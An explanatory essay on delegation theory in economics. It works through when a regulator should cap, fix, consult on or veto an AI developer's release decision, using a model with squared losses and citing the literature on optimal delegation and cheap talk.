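# Delegating safety decisions to better-informed firms with different interests

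## The regulator, the firm and the decision between them

Delegation theory, a branch of economics, studies when to hand a decision to someone who knows more about it but wants something different. It is part of principal-agent theory, in which one party, the agent, acts and another, the principal, bears some of the consequences. A company's headquarters faces this problem when a regional manager decides how much to invest, and a legislature faces it when it relies on a specialist committee. Safety regulators face it almost everywhere, because the people who run a chemical plant, a bank or an AI company usually understand its dangers better than any official does, but also profit from taking some of the risks.

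In regulation, the principal is the regulator, which holds authority over a decision and may delegate it. The agent is the firm, which is better informed and may receive that authority. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, described pollution control this way, with society as the principal and the polluter as its agent. He added that the relationship becomes a problem only when there is uncertainty, and especially when the two sides know different things. A regulator that knows less than the firm can't be sure which decision is right, so it must choose how much discretion to leave the firm. The best choice depends on how much their interests differ and whether anyone can check what the firm says.

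### Hidden information and hidden action

A regulator can lack information about what the firm knows or about what it does. Arrow called these problems hidden information and hidden action. He preferred these names to the insurance terms "adverse selection" and "moral hazard", which he thought fitted only special cases. Effort is the usual hidden action. A patient cannot tell how diligently a physician worked, even after recovering, because recovery also depends partly on luck. With hidden information, the principal may see the action but not know whether it was the right one. In Arrow's example, the managers of a factory in a planned economy know what it could produce, but the central planners do not. The managers have good reason to understate the factory's capacity, because a lower target is easier to meet.

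Hidden action and hidden information call for different remedies. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) traced the hidden-action problem to the fact that a contract cannot depend on an action nobody observes. If the principal could observe everything, a contract that punished the wrong action would be enough. He proved that, in his model, any extra information about an action the principal cannot fully observe can make both parties better off, even if that information is imperfect. This is a strong argument for inspections, logs and audits, but it applies less well to hidden information, because an inspector could watch the firm make its choice and still lack the knowledge to judge it.

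Safety regulation involves both hidden information and hidden action. Suppose an AI developer is about to release a new model. It has formed a view of how dangerous the model is, based on test results and on staff who have spent months with the system. That view is hidden information, because the regulator cannot see it. How hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities is a hidden action, and so is the care the company takes after launch to keep its safeguards working. The two problems affect each other, since a developer that tests half-heartedly has less information worth deferring to. They are easier to analyze separately, though, and the basic delegation model covers only hidden information. In that model, the regulator can see the firm's decision and enforce limits on it, but cannot see the fact that makes one decision better than another.

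### A release decision on a scale from 0 to 1

Suppose the developer must decide how permissively to release its new model, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (unrestricted release). Intermediate values represent arrangements such as access for vetted customers only, or public access behind filters that block dangerous requests. The hidden state, written θ (theta), is the most permissive release that is still safe. The developer knows θ, but the regulator knows only that it lies between 0 and 1 and, in the simplest version, regards every value as equally likely.

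The regulator wants the release, a, to equal θ. Anything higher is dangerous, and anything lower withholds a useful product for no gain in safety. The developer wants θ + b. The distance b is its bias: the gap between the decision it prefers and the decision the regulator would want with the same information. Revenue might create such a gap, or harms that fall on people other than the developer's customers. Each side's loss is the square of its distance from what it wants:

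- regulator's loss = (a − θ)²
- firm's loss = (a − θ − b)²

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, call this the canonical specification, and much of the literature works with it.

Suppose the developer's bias b is 0.2 and the model is safe up to 0.5. Left alone, the developer picks 0.7, and the regulator's loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The regulator could have avoided this loss by ordering 0.5 in advance, but only by luck. If the true state had been 0.1, the same order would have led to a loss of 0.16, four times the loss from the developer's bias. Delegation theory is largely about weighing the loss from the regulator's ignorance against the loss from the developer's bias.

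Some of these assumptions are for convenience. Economists usually allow decisions above 1 because this simplifies the arithmetic, although no real release corresponds to such a decision. This developer would prefer a decision above 1 whenever the safe level is above 0.8. Economists also assume that the regulator knows b and that b is the same in every state. Squaring the distance makes a release that is too cautious as bad as one that is too permissive by the same amount, which is hard to defend when the danger is a catastrophe.

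Both sides do, however, want a more permissive release when the model is safer. He and colleagues call such preferences partially aligned, and the case for delegating depends on this overlap. A developer that wanted 1 whatever its tests showed would make the same choice in every state, so the regulator would gain nothing from its knowledge.

### Money, promises and proof

In many principal-agent problems, the principal can pay for good behaviour. Economists call such payments transfers, along with taxes and fines that vary with what the firm reports or does. The basic delegation model has no transfers, so the regulator can only decide which choices to permit, and the firm then takes the one it likes best. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, trace this approach to a 1977 work by Holmstrom and defend its use in regulation partly on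 the ground that regulators often have no authority to tax or subsidise firms. They study a monopolist that knows its own costs better than its regulator does, and find conditions under which a simple price ceiling is the best rule, although it is not the best rule in the standard version with transfers.

The regulator still has to enforce the limit. The model allows a fine for breaking it, provided the fine is heavy enough that no firm would choose to pay it. But the regulator cannot charge the developer a little more for each step towards 1.

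Commitment is the regulator's ability to bind itself in advance not to overrule a permitted choice. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) assumes that the principal commits to a set of decisions and the agent chooses from that set. Such a promise is hard to keep. When the developer picks 0.7, a regulator who knows that b is 0.2 can work out that the safe level is 0.5, and is then tempted to order 0.5 instead. A developer that expects this will inflate its choice, and the regulator can no longer infer the safe level from it.

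Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, show the difference commitment makes in a set-up of the same form, in which a regional manager wants more factory capacity than headquarters does. Under commitment, headquarters fixes beforehand how it will act on each report the manager might make. Without it, headquarters hears the manager's message and then does whatever seems best. The message is then cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. The manager's knowledge is the same in both cases, but its value to headquarters differs.

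Information is verifiable if a third party can check it against evidence. If the developer could prove the value of θ, the regulator would not need to delegate, because it could ask for the proof and order the right release. Some of what a developer knows is nearly verifiable, such as test scores, which an outsider with access to the model can check by rerunning the test. A developer's judgement that nobody will find a way round the safeguards is much harder to check.

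Anthropic (2026) described such a case in February 2026, in the log of changes to its safety policy. The company had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An outsider can hardly verify a subjective assessment. The passage also suggests that the firm itself may observe θ only imprecisely, whereas in the basic model it observes θ exactly.

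### Planning, acting and output

A regulation is rarely a single number on a scale. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides what a firm does into planning, acting and output, and sorts regulations by the stage at which they intervene. At the acting stage, a regulator prescribes technologies or steps, such as a particular device for cleaning exhaust gases. At the output stage, it prescribes results, such as a limit on emissions, and leaves the means to the firm. At the planning stage, it requires the firm to analyse its own hazards and write its own procedures for controlling them, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

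American meat and poultry plants work under such a rule, which the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. Each plant must identify the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and write down what it will do when a reading exceeds the limit. The plant chooses the limits and needs no approval beforehand, but inspectors may review the plan and its records and can later find the plan inadequate.

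The argument for intervening this early rests partly on ruling out the alternatives. Output rules need an output that the government can measure at reasonable cost, and technology rules need similar firms and fairly stable methods. Where both conditions fail, Coglianese and Lazer argue, firms know much more than the regulator, and letting them design their own controls could bring large gains. Frontier AI seems to be such a case, because the technology changes from one model to the next and the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe, which regulators need to prevent rather than wait to measure. But Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms have no motive of their own to bear the costs of social goals or to reveal what they know, and they expect little from planning rules unless the regulator can get firms to take those goals seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out.

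A developer that designs its own safety process is working at the planning stage. In the release example, it chooses the tests it will use to estimate θ and the rule that sets the release based on that estimate, not just a point on the scale.

### What a safety framework contains

Developers record these choices in safety frameworks, which state how they will assess and limit severe risks from their AI models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve companies described safeguards for the released product and addressed accountability and revisions to the framework. Eleven covered protecting the model's weights (the files that hold the trained system) from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without further protection,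 such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Nine said when or how often they would test their models, and seven committed to testing in a way that does not underestimate them. Nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development. Revisions to a framework can be substantial. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, now provides for public risk reports, which the company aims to put before outside reviewers. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but some laws now require them.

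How tightly a framework binds the developer that wrote it depends a good deal on its wording. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and noted that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A developer could apply such a threshold faithfully and still choose θ + b.

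### One mind and a faithful servant

The delegation model treats the firm as a single decision-maker with one bias, b. A real developer has safety researchers, sales staff and a board, who may disagree about θ as well as about what to do. Two of Anthropic's arrangements would have little point without such disagreement. Employees have channels for reporting breaches of the company's safety policy, under a policy against retaliation. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its stated mission, has also had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. If b results from an internal contest, a regulator may be able to shrink it by strengthening one side, an option the model leaves out when it treats b as fixed.

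Firms also overlook things. Coglianese and Lazer mention a behavioural theory in which managers settle for what is good enough, so a planning rule may work by drawing their attention to a hazard they had neglected. The parameter b does not capture this inattention. Arrow pointed out that principal-agent models, which reward and punish with money, also leave out professional ethics and reputation, which do much to keep physicians responsible.

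The single scale is also a simplification. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that when an agent has two decisions to make, the principal can gain by bundling them. If the agent's bias is large enough, the principal does best to fix the sum of the two decisions and let the agent choose the difference between them, even when neither decision on its own would justify any discretion. By loose analogy, a regulator might let a developer accept more risk in one product if it accepts less in another.

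The regulator wants exactly what the public wants. Coglianese and Lazer state the same assumption in a footnote, but Kundu and Nilssen (2020) drop it. *Delegation of Regulation* studies a government that hands regulation to bureaucrats who know the industry better than it does but have different preferences, which the paper calls bureaucratic drift. The regulator is then an agent as well. Suppose the developer's preferred release is 0.2 above what the public would want, and the regulator's is 0.1 above it. The regulator's preference is only 0.1 away from the developer's, so it will tend to give the developer more discretion than the public would.

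## Fixed rules, a free hand and bounded discretion compared

Holmstrom set out the delegation problem in his Stanford dissertation, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, submitted in December 1977. Economists usually start from the version he published in 1984. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes that version as having the same form as the release example, with squared losses, a constant bias b and every state from 0 to 1 equally likely.

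Holmstrom proposed letting the agent choose freely up to a limit. Later economists examined whether this rule was still best under looser assumptions, in work that Ball and Gao (2023) trace in *Benefiting from Bias*. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the bias grow or shrink steadily with the state, and Alonso and Matouschek then allowed any pattern of bias. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, allowed losses that aren't squared. A simple limit still works best in many of these settings, but in others the regulator does better by also forbidding choices in the middle of the range.

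The regulator only needs a list of permitted releases. If it instead asked the developer to report the safe level θ and promised a particular release for each possible report, the developer would give whichever report led to the release it liked best, because nobody can check the report. The promised releases would therefore work as a menu. This is why Alonso and Matouschek could reduce the whole contracting problem to choosing a set of permitted decisions. A fixed rule is a set with one member, a free hand is the entire scale, and bounded discretion is anything in between.

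### Weighing bias against ignorance

With a free hand, the developer releases at θ + b in every state. The regulator's loss is b² each time, so its average loss is b² whatever it believes about θ.

Under a fixed rule, the developer must release at the same level c in every state. The regulator's average loss then has two parts:

- average of (c − θ)² = variance of θ + (c − average of θ)²

The variance is the average squared distance between θ and its mean, so it measures how uncertain the regulator is. No choice of c can reduce it, but the regulator can bring the other part of the expected loss to zero by ordering the release that would be right on average. The best fixed rule therefore has an expected loss equal to the variance.

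A free hand beats that rule when b² is smaller than the variance, or equivalently when b is smaller than its square root, the standard deviation. This holds for any beliefs the regulator might have about θ. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 1/2 and the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, so the break-even bias is about 0.289. A regulator choosing only between these two options would give a free hand to a developer with a bias of 0.2, with a loss of 0.04, and would order a release of 0.5 from a developer with a bias of 0.3, whose free hand would produce a loss of 0.09.

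Whether the regulator should give the developer a free hand depends as much on what the regulator already knows as on the developer's bias. Suppose outside testing narrows θ to between 0.4 and 0.6. The standard deviation falls to about 0.058, and giving a free hand to a developer with a bias of only 0.1 is now worse for the regulator than ordering release at 0.5. The developer's bias hasn't changed, but the regulator has less to gain from the developer's knowledge.

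### The best cap

The regulator can usually do better than either a fixed rule or a free hand. A developer with a free hand chooses a release level above 1 when its model is very safe. That is too permissive in every possible state, so the regulator loses nothing by forbidding it, and should set the cap below 1.

Suppose the regulator sets a cap at c. The developer still gets the release it wants, θ + b, as long as θ is below c − b. In all higher states it releases at c. With θ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the regulator's average loss is:

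- b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The part before the plus sign is the loss from states in which the developer acts on its own preference, and the rest is the loss from states in which the cap binds. Lowering the cap by a tiny amount reduces the average loss by b² times that amount, because the developer exercises its full bias in fewer states. It also adds (1 − c)² times that amount, because very safe models are released more cautiously than they should be. These effects balance when 1 − c equals b, so the best cap is 1 − b. Substituting it into the formula gives an average loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

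Amador and Bagwell's general condition gives the same answer. The best cap equals the release the regulator would order if it knew only that the cap was binding. With a bias of 0.3, the best cap is 0.7, and it binds whenever θ is above 0.4. The average of the values between 0.4 and 1 is also 0.7.

The table compares the regulator's average loss under each arrangement.

| Bias b | Free hand | Best fixed rule (0.5) | Best cap | Loss under that cap | States in which the cap binds |
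|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 100% |

In the row for 0.3, a cap at 0.7 does better than both the fixed rule and a free hand, with a loss about a third lower than the rule's. A regulator that compared only the rule and a free hand would take the decision away from the developer, because the rule has the lower loss of the two. The developer also prefers the cap to the rule, since its own average loss is 0.072 under the cap and 0.173 under the rule.

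However, a cap has a serious weakness because it restrains the developer only when the model is fairly safe. In the same example, a model that is safe only up to 0.1 is released at 0.4, just as it would be with no cap. Two thirds of the regulator's remaining loss comes from the 40% of states in which the model is least safe. A cap is therefore a poor fit for a regulator that fears a reckless release more than an over-cautious one.

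As the developer's bias grows, discretion loses most of its value before it disappears. With a bias of 0.4, the developer chooses only releases between 0.4 and 0.6, and the regulator's loss is only about a tenth lower than under the fixed rule. With a bias of 0.5, the developer wants at least 0.5 even when no release is safe. The best cap has also fallen to 0.5, so the developer chooses 0.5 in every state and the cap becomes a fixed rule. For any larger bias, the regulator should order 0.5.

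In this simple model, a rigid rule is best once the bias reaches half the width of the range in which θ might lie, provided θ is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The threshold is 0.5 when the range has a width of 1, but if the regulator knows that θ is between 0.4 and 0.6, a bias of 0.1 is enough to make discretion worthless.

One result in the table depends on allowing releases above 1. If the scale stops at 1, a firm with a free hand is in effect capped at 1, and the loss falls to b² − (2/3)b³. With a bias of 0.3 that is 0.072, slightly better than the fixed rule, and the break-even bias rises from 0.289 to about 0.326. The best cap still has the lowest loss, which is unchanged.

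### What a set of permitted choices can achieve

No set of permitted choices can make the firm keep responding to its test results but add only half of its usual bias, though a regulator might prefer that to a cap. As Amador and Bagwell explain, the decision can rise smoothly with the state (here, the model's safety) only where it is the firm's own preferred decision. If the regulator intended a lower level of release, the firm would choose the slightly higher level meant for a slightly safer model.

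The regulator can let the firm choose freely, make it choose the same decision over a range of states, or make it jump from one decision to another by forbidding everything between them. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, call such patterns "escalators and stairs". The firm's choice rises with the state on an escalator and stays constant on a stair. A cap produces an escalator with a single stair at the top. If the regulator forbids a middle range of decisions, the firm jumps across the gap at the state where it is indifferent between the decisions on either side.

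A single unbroken range of permitted choices is therefore best unless a gap in it would help. Suppose the regulator allows everything below the cap except releases between 0.5 and 0.6. A developer that wanted 0.52 settles for 0.5, which is closer to what the regulator wants, while one that wanted 0.58 moves up to 0.6, which is further away. If all states are equally likely, these moves cancel out on average. But they make the developer's errors more uneven, which raises the regulator's average squared loss in the affected states from b² to b² + g²/12, where g is the width of the gap. The regulator should therefore leave the range below the cap unbroken.

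### When forbidding the middle helps

The moves no longer cancel if low states are much more likely than high ones. More developers then move down than up, and the regulator may gain from the gap. For a constant bias b, Ball and Gao show that an unbroken range is best exactly when the density of θ, the curve showing how likely each value is, never falls at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. With a bias of 0.2, the density could fall by up to about 39% over each tenth of the scale before a gap started to help. With a bias of 0.4, the limit is about 22%. A regulator that thinks most new AI models are dangerous and only a few are very safe could well believe that the density falls steeply enough for a gap to help.

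Gaps are most useful when there are only a few possible states. Suppose the developer's model is either too dangerous to release at all (θ = 0) or completely safe (θ = 1), with equal probability, and the bias is 0.3. Under a cap of 1, the developer releases the dangerous model at 0.3. If the regulator instead permits only 0 and 1, the developer withholds the dangerous model, because 0 is closer than 1 to its preferred 0.3, and releases the safe model at 1. The regulator gets exactly what it wants in both cases, and the same rule works for any bias below 0.5.

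Anesi and Seidmann study this kind of problem with any finite number of equally spaced states. They find that the regulator generally gains by ruling out intermediate decisions, unless the bias is so large that the regulator should permit only one decision. Their real-world example is the instructions that American judges give to juries. Many people think that juries are too eager to agree on a verdict and may compromise on a lesser charge when the evidence for a serious one is unclear. But a jury may convict only of an offence that it agrees took place. If the jurors think the defendant may have committed murder but definitely did not commit manslaughter, they can't settle on manslaughter, and must acquit if they still have reasonable doubts about the murder.

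Melumad and Shibano found that gaps in the permitted range can also help when a firm responds too little to what it knows. Suppose a developer's preferred release is 0.4 + 0.2θ, so it wants a release between 0.4 and 0.6 whatever its tests show. It has no bias on average, but it is too permissive with dangerous models and too cautious with safe ones. If the developer has a free hand, the regulator's loss is 0.053. Neither a cap nor a floor would help, because either would make the developer even less responsive. If the regulator instead allows only 0.25 and 0.75, the developer chooses 0.25 when θ is below one half and 0.75 when θ is above it, and the regulator's loss falls to 0.021. With evenly spread states and squared losses, a two-point menu like this one beats a free hand when the firm's preferred decision moves less than half as far as the state does.

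However, a gap is risky when the regulator is unsure of its facts. The two-point menu for the dangerous or safe model works only because no intermediate state exists. If θ could be 0.5, a developer with a bias of 0.3 would want 0.8 and choose 1, fully releasing a model that is only half safe. The best cap for evenly spread states would have limited the release to 0.7.

### How general the case for a cap is

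Alonso and Matouschek show that a single range of permitted choices is optimal when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Amador and Bagwell give simple conditions under which that range is a cap, without requiring losses to be squared. They assume that the bias is small enough for discretion to be worthwhile and that the difference between the two sides' payoffs depends only on the decision, apart from terms the decision cannot affect. The firm must want a higher decision than the regulator does wherever the cap leaves it free, and high states must be at least as likely as low ones. The firm's payoff must also never be more than twice as sharply curved as the regulator's, where curvature is how quickly the loss from each additional step away from the ideal grows.

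The running example meets all these conditions. A real case might fail the condition on likelihoods, since regulators often have reason to think that bad states are more common than good ones. But this condition is stricter than necessary, because Ball and Gao allow the density to fall, provided it does not fall too fast. A small bias also makes the conditions easier to satisfy. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) finds that, for a broad class of payoffs, a cap is optimal if the bias is small enough and high states are at least as likely as low ones.

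Regulators often allow exceptions to a limit for firms willing to complete a burdensome procedure. Economists call this "money burning", because the effort uses resources and benefits nobody. Amador and Bagwell allow for it and assume that the burden reduces both sides' payoffs equally. In the running example, the exception is not worth having. It could help sort firms, since a developer with a very safe model gains more from exceeding the cap and should be readier to put up with the paperwork, but the waste outweighs what the regulator gains from better-matched decisions. With transfers, somebody receives the money, so if little is lost on the way, the two sides can together do better than under a simple cap.

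The best-known caps are in international trade. Members of the World Trade Organization mostly promise to keep a tariff at or below an agreed maximum, rather than to charge an exact rate. In Amador and Bagwell's model, each government knows privately how much pressure it faces from its own industries, and it ignores the harm its tariffs do abroad. The agreement therefore sets a maximum and lets the government choose any rate up to it. In practice, governments often charge less than the maximum. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate that world trade would fall by 9.9% if the major economies raised their tariffs to the permitted levels.

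The United States Congress has placed similar limits on the president. Under the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, the president could negotiate cuts of up to 50% in American tariffs. Congress reduced the limit to 15% in 1955, with an exception for very high tariffs, set it at 20% in 1958, and returned it to 50% in 1962. Bagwell and Amador treat Congress as the principal and the president as an agent who prefers lower tariffs and who learns during the talks how much the other country's concessions are worth. The limit on cuts then acts as a floor on tariffs rather than a cap.

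Some versions of the law also set a "peril point" for each product, the tariff level below which further cuts would seriously harm domestic producers. The president could go below it but had to explain the decision publicly. This requirement was enough to deter the United States from matching a European offer to cut tariffs by 20% in the trade talks of 1961 and 1962. In Bagwell and Amador's model, a president would never choose to take on such a burden under the best rule.

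These cases show that legislatures and governments use caps, and that agents sometimes choose less than the cap allows, as the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence that lawmakers chose caps for the theory's reasons. Bagwell and Amador derive conditions under which a limit is optimal, but they do not test whether Congress was responding to the president's bias and private information. Other scholars explain the 1934 act as a way for members of Congress to stop trading votes for one another's tariffs.

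### Does the regulator do best with an ally?

The ally principle, a rule of thumb in political science, holds that a principal should delegate to agents who share its aims and give them more discretion than it gives others. This is a common result in formal models of legislatures delegating to bureaucracies, including those of David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran (1999), where the legislature does best with the agent whose preferences are closest to its own.

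In the basic delegation model, the regulator's loss under the best cap rises with the developer's bias, b, until b reaches 0.5, so the regulator would prefer the less biased of two equally informed developers. The best cap, 1 − b, falls as the bias rises, so a more biased developer should get less discretion. Ball and Gao show that this result about the cap holds beyond the uniform case. Under their conditions, which allow the bias to vary with the state, a firm that is more biased in every state should face a lower cap.

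The advice about how much discretion to give is the more fragile of the two. Suppose θ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, each equally likely, on a scale that stops at 1. If the bias is 0.3, the best menu is 0, 0.6 and 1. The regulator would prefer to offer 0.5 in the middle, but a developer whose model is safe up to 0.5 wants 0.8 and would choose 1 over 0.5. Raising the middle option to 0.6 is just enough to prevent this, if the developer settles ties in the regulator's favour. If the bias rises to 0.35, the same developer wants 0.85, and the regulator has to raise the middle option to 0.7. The more biased developer therefore gets the same number of options, and one of them is more permissive.

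Anesi and Seidmann find the same pattern in general. When there are only a few states, a small increase in the agent's bias usually moves the permitted decisions upwards without reducing their number. The regulator is still worse off with the more biased agent, so the advice to choose an ally still holds in their model.

That advice can fail too, if the firm must work to find out the state. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent starts out as ignorant as the principal and decides how much effort to put into an experiment, which reveals either the state or nothing. The principal can make the agent try harder by forbidding the decision that an uninformed agent would like best, because failure is then worse for the agent. If the two sides have identical interests, the principal would also want that decision after a failed experiment, so forbidding it hurts both of them. If the agent is slightly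 biased, their favourite decisions after a failed experiment differ, and the principal can forbid the agent's while keeping its own.

The exception is narrow. In Ball and Gao's example with evenly spread states, the principal's preferred bias is at most about 0.045, whereas delegation to an informed agent is worthwhile for any bias up to 0.5. A regulator facing a developer with a bias of 0.2 or 0.3 should still want that bias to be smaller.

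The ally principle applies to agents who are equally well informed, but political leaders often have to choose between a loyal appointee and a more expert one. Anesi and Seidmann show that a principal need not prefer the more expert of two equally biased agents when their bias is intermediate, both in their own model and in Holmstrom's.

The release example shows why. Take a developer with a bias of 0.2 and θ spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the developer knows θ exactly, the regulator's best option is a cap at 0.8, with a loss of 0.029. Now suppose the developer's tests reveal only whether θ is above or below 0.5, and the regulator knows this. The regulator can permit just two releases, 0.25 and 0.75. After a bad result the developer believes that θ is 0.25 on average, so it would like to release at 0.45, and 0.25 is the closer of its two options. After a good result it chooses 0.75. The regulator's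 loss is 0.021, lower than with the better-informed developer. A developer that knew θ exactly would exploit these two options by choosing 0.75 whenever θ was above 0.3.

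## Asking the firm or keeping a veto instead of delegating

A regulator that sets a cap gives up the final decision on everything below it. Many regulators would rather keep that decision and ask the firm what it knows. In the running example, the developer would report how safe its model is, and the regulator would order whatever release seemed best. But the developer may slant its report because it knows how the regulator will use it.

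### Why advice is coarse

If the regulator asked for an exact figure, the developer would inflate it, just as it would inflate a choice that it expected the regulator to overrule. Whatever discount the regulator applied, the developer would gain by raising the figure a little further, so the regulator couldn't trust it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much information a firm can convey when lying carries no penalty. The firm reveals only which of several intervals the hidden state lies in. With a bias of 0.1, there are at most two intervals, below 0.3 and above it. If the firm says "below", the regulator orders a release of 0.15, the average of that interval. If it says "above", the regulator orders 0.65. A firm whose model is safe up to 0.2 would like a release of 0.3. It would therefore like to exaggerate slightly, but it can only do so by saying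 "above", and 0.65 is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so it tells the truth.

High claims are vaguer than low ones. In *The Economics of Advice*, Ottaviani (2000) works through the running example, in which each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. When the bias b is 0.1, the two intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7. A third would not fit, because three intervals would need a scale longer than 1.2 even if the lowest had almost no length. The lower interval shrinks as the bias grows, covering only the states below 0.1 when b is 0.2 and vanishing when b reaches 1/4. At or above that bias, nothing the developer says is credible, and the regulator orders 0.5, as it would have done without asking.

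With n intervals, the regulator's average loss is:

- 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3

For a bias of 0.1 and two intervals, the regulator's average loss from asking is about 0.031, about three times the 0.010 it loses when it lets the developer choose. The developer's average loss is 0.041 when the regulator asks and zero when the developer chooses, so both sides would gain if the regulator let the developer choose. The figures for asking also assume that the two sides settle on the most informative way of communicating, but there is always another possible outcome in which the developer says nothing useful and the regulator doesn't listen.

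### When delegation beats consultation

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that the principal does better to delegate than to consult, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the running example, giving the firm a free hand beats asking it whenever its answer would convey any information. When the firm's bias is between 0.25 and 0.289, the regulator learns nothing by asking, but still does better with a free hand than with an order of 0.5. Above 0.289, as before, the order is better.

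As the developer's interests move closer to the regulator's, the developer reveals more when asked, but consultation falls further behind delegation in relative terms. With a bias of 0.01, the developer can credibly distinguish seven intervals, but the regulator still loses about 0.0033 by asking, compared with 0.0001 by delegating. The loss from delegating shrinks with the square of the bias, while the loss from vague advice shrinks roughly in proportion to the bias.

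Asking the developer, like delegating to it, is worth less when the regulator already knows a lot. If the regulator knows that θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a bias of 0.05 is enough to make the developer's statements worthless, because it is a quarter of the width of that range.

Dessein also found cases in which the principal should delegate to an intermediary, who then consults the agent. Suppose the developer's bias is 0.2 and the regulator hands the decision to an industry body with a bias of 0.15. Because their biases are close, the developer shares information with the body fairly openly, and the regulator's loss is about 0.038, compared with 0.040 if the developer decides alone. The gain is small, and a simple cap on the developer reduces the loss further.

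### When asking does as well or better

Dessein's result depends on the regulator knowing the firm's bias. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, added uncertainty about the bias to Crawford and Sobel's model and found that a decision-maker may then do better to keep control and ask. In an example from Ottaviani, the developer is equally likely to want 0.2 more or 0.2 less than the regulator, and the regulator cannot tell which. A developer that requests 0.5 might have a model that is safe up to 0.3 or one that is safe up to 0.7, so 0.5 is right on average and the regulator is content to grant it. If the regulator grants requests between 0.2 and 0.8 and moves all others to the nearer limit, its loss is 0.029, as low as under the best bounded discretion, and it doesn't have to promise anything.

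This exception probably doesn't help safety regulators much. They may be unsure how strongly a developer favours a permissive release, but they seldom have reason to think it as likely to be too cautious as too permissive. Ottaviani conjectured that delegation keeps its advantage when the bias is uncertain in size but known to be positive.

A yes-or-no decision is a more relevant exception. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, study a project that is either good or bad and that the principal can only accept or reject. With only two possible answers, the agent cannot distort its advice slightly. If its bias is small, the principal always follows its recommendation, so asking produces the same decisions as delegating. If the principal also has its own evidence, asking is strictly better than delegating, even if the principal would delegate only when that evidence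 is inconclusive. A regulator that runs its own tests and faces a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to allow a finished product on the market, therefore has a better case for keeping control than the release example suggests. The case weakens if the developer can adjust the product, because the decision is then a matter of degree again.

People are also more honest, or more trusting, than the theory assumes. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which a manager chose among three projects and only a worker knew which was best. The two wanted the same project in three of the four possible states and opposite ones in the fourth. Managers often kept the decision and asked the worker. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when their interests conflicted, so their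 messages were more informative than the standard benchmarks predicted. When managers did delegate, they restricted the worker's options more tightly as conflict became more likely.

A few credulous managers may be enough to produce this pattern. Ottaviani shows how that could work in the running example, if releases above 1 are allowed. If the developer's bias is 0.1 and it thinks there is an even chance that the regulator will take its report literally, it reports θ + 0.2. A sophisticated regulator subtracts 0.2 and learns the exact truth, while a credulous one releases the model at a level 0.2 too high. The regulator's average loss across the two cases is 0.02, lower than when the developer knows it faces a sophisticated regulator. But a regulator can hardly plan to benefit from this, since the developer must believe that the regulator might be fooled. The experiment also differs from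 the release problem, where a developer with a constant bias has a reason to exaggerate in every state.

### A veto when refusal means no release

Regulators often combine asking with delegating by letting the firm propose and keeping the right to refuse. Under licensing, for example, the developer applies to release its model in a certain form, and the regulator approves or refuses. In the theory of vetoes, the outcome after a refusal is called the default. Under licensing the default is 0, meaning no release.

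In *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016) worked out the possible outcomes for every default. Suppose again that b is 0.1. If each developer asked for what it wanted, a request for 0.15 would reveal that its model was safe only up to 0.05. The regulator would refuse, because not releasing the model is closer to 0.05 than releasing it at 0.15. Developers with dangerous models therefore make the same request as others whose models are somewhat more or less safe. In the most informative outcome, developers whose models are safe up to less than 0.1 all ask for 0.1, and those whose models are safe up to between 0.1 and 0.2 all ask for 0.3. The regulator is just willing to accept each request, given the average safety of the models behind it. Everyone with a safer model asks for θ + 0.1 and gets it.

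The regulator never refuses, and its average loss is 0.0107, slightly more than if it let developers choose freely. The veto restrains the developers with the most dangerous models, but it also leads those with slightly less dangerous models to ask for more than they want. Real licensing authorities do refuse applications, no doubt partly because applicants misjudge what will pass.

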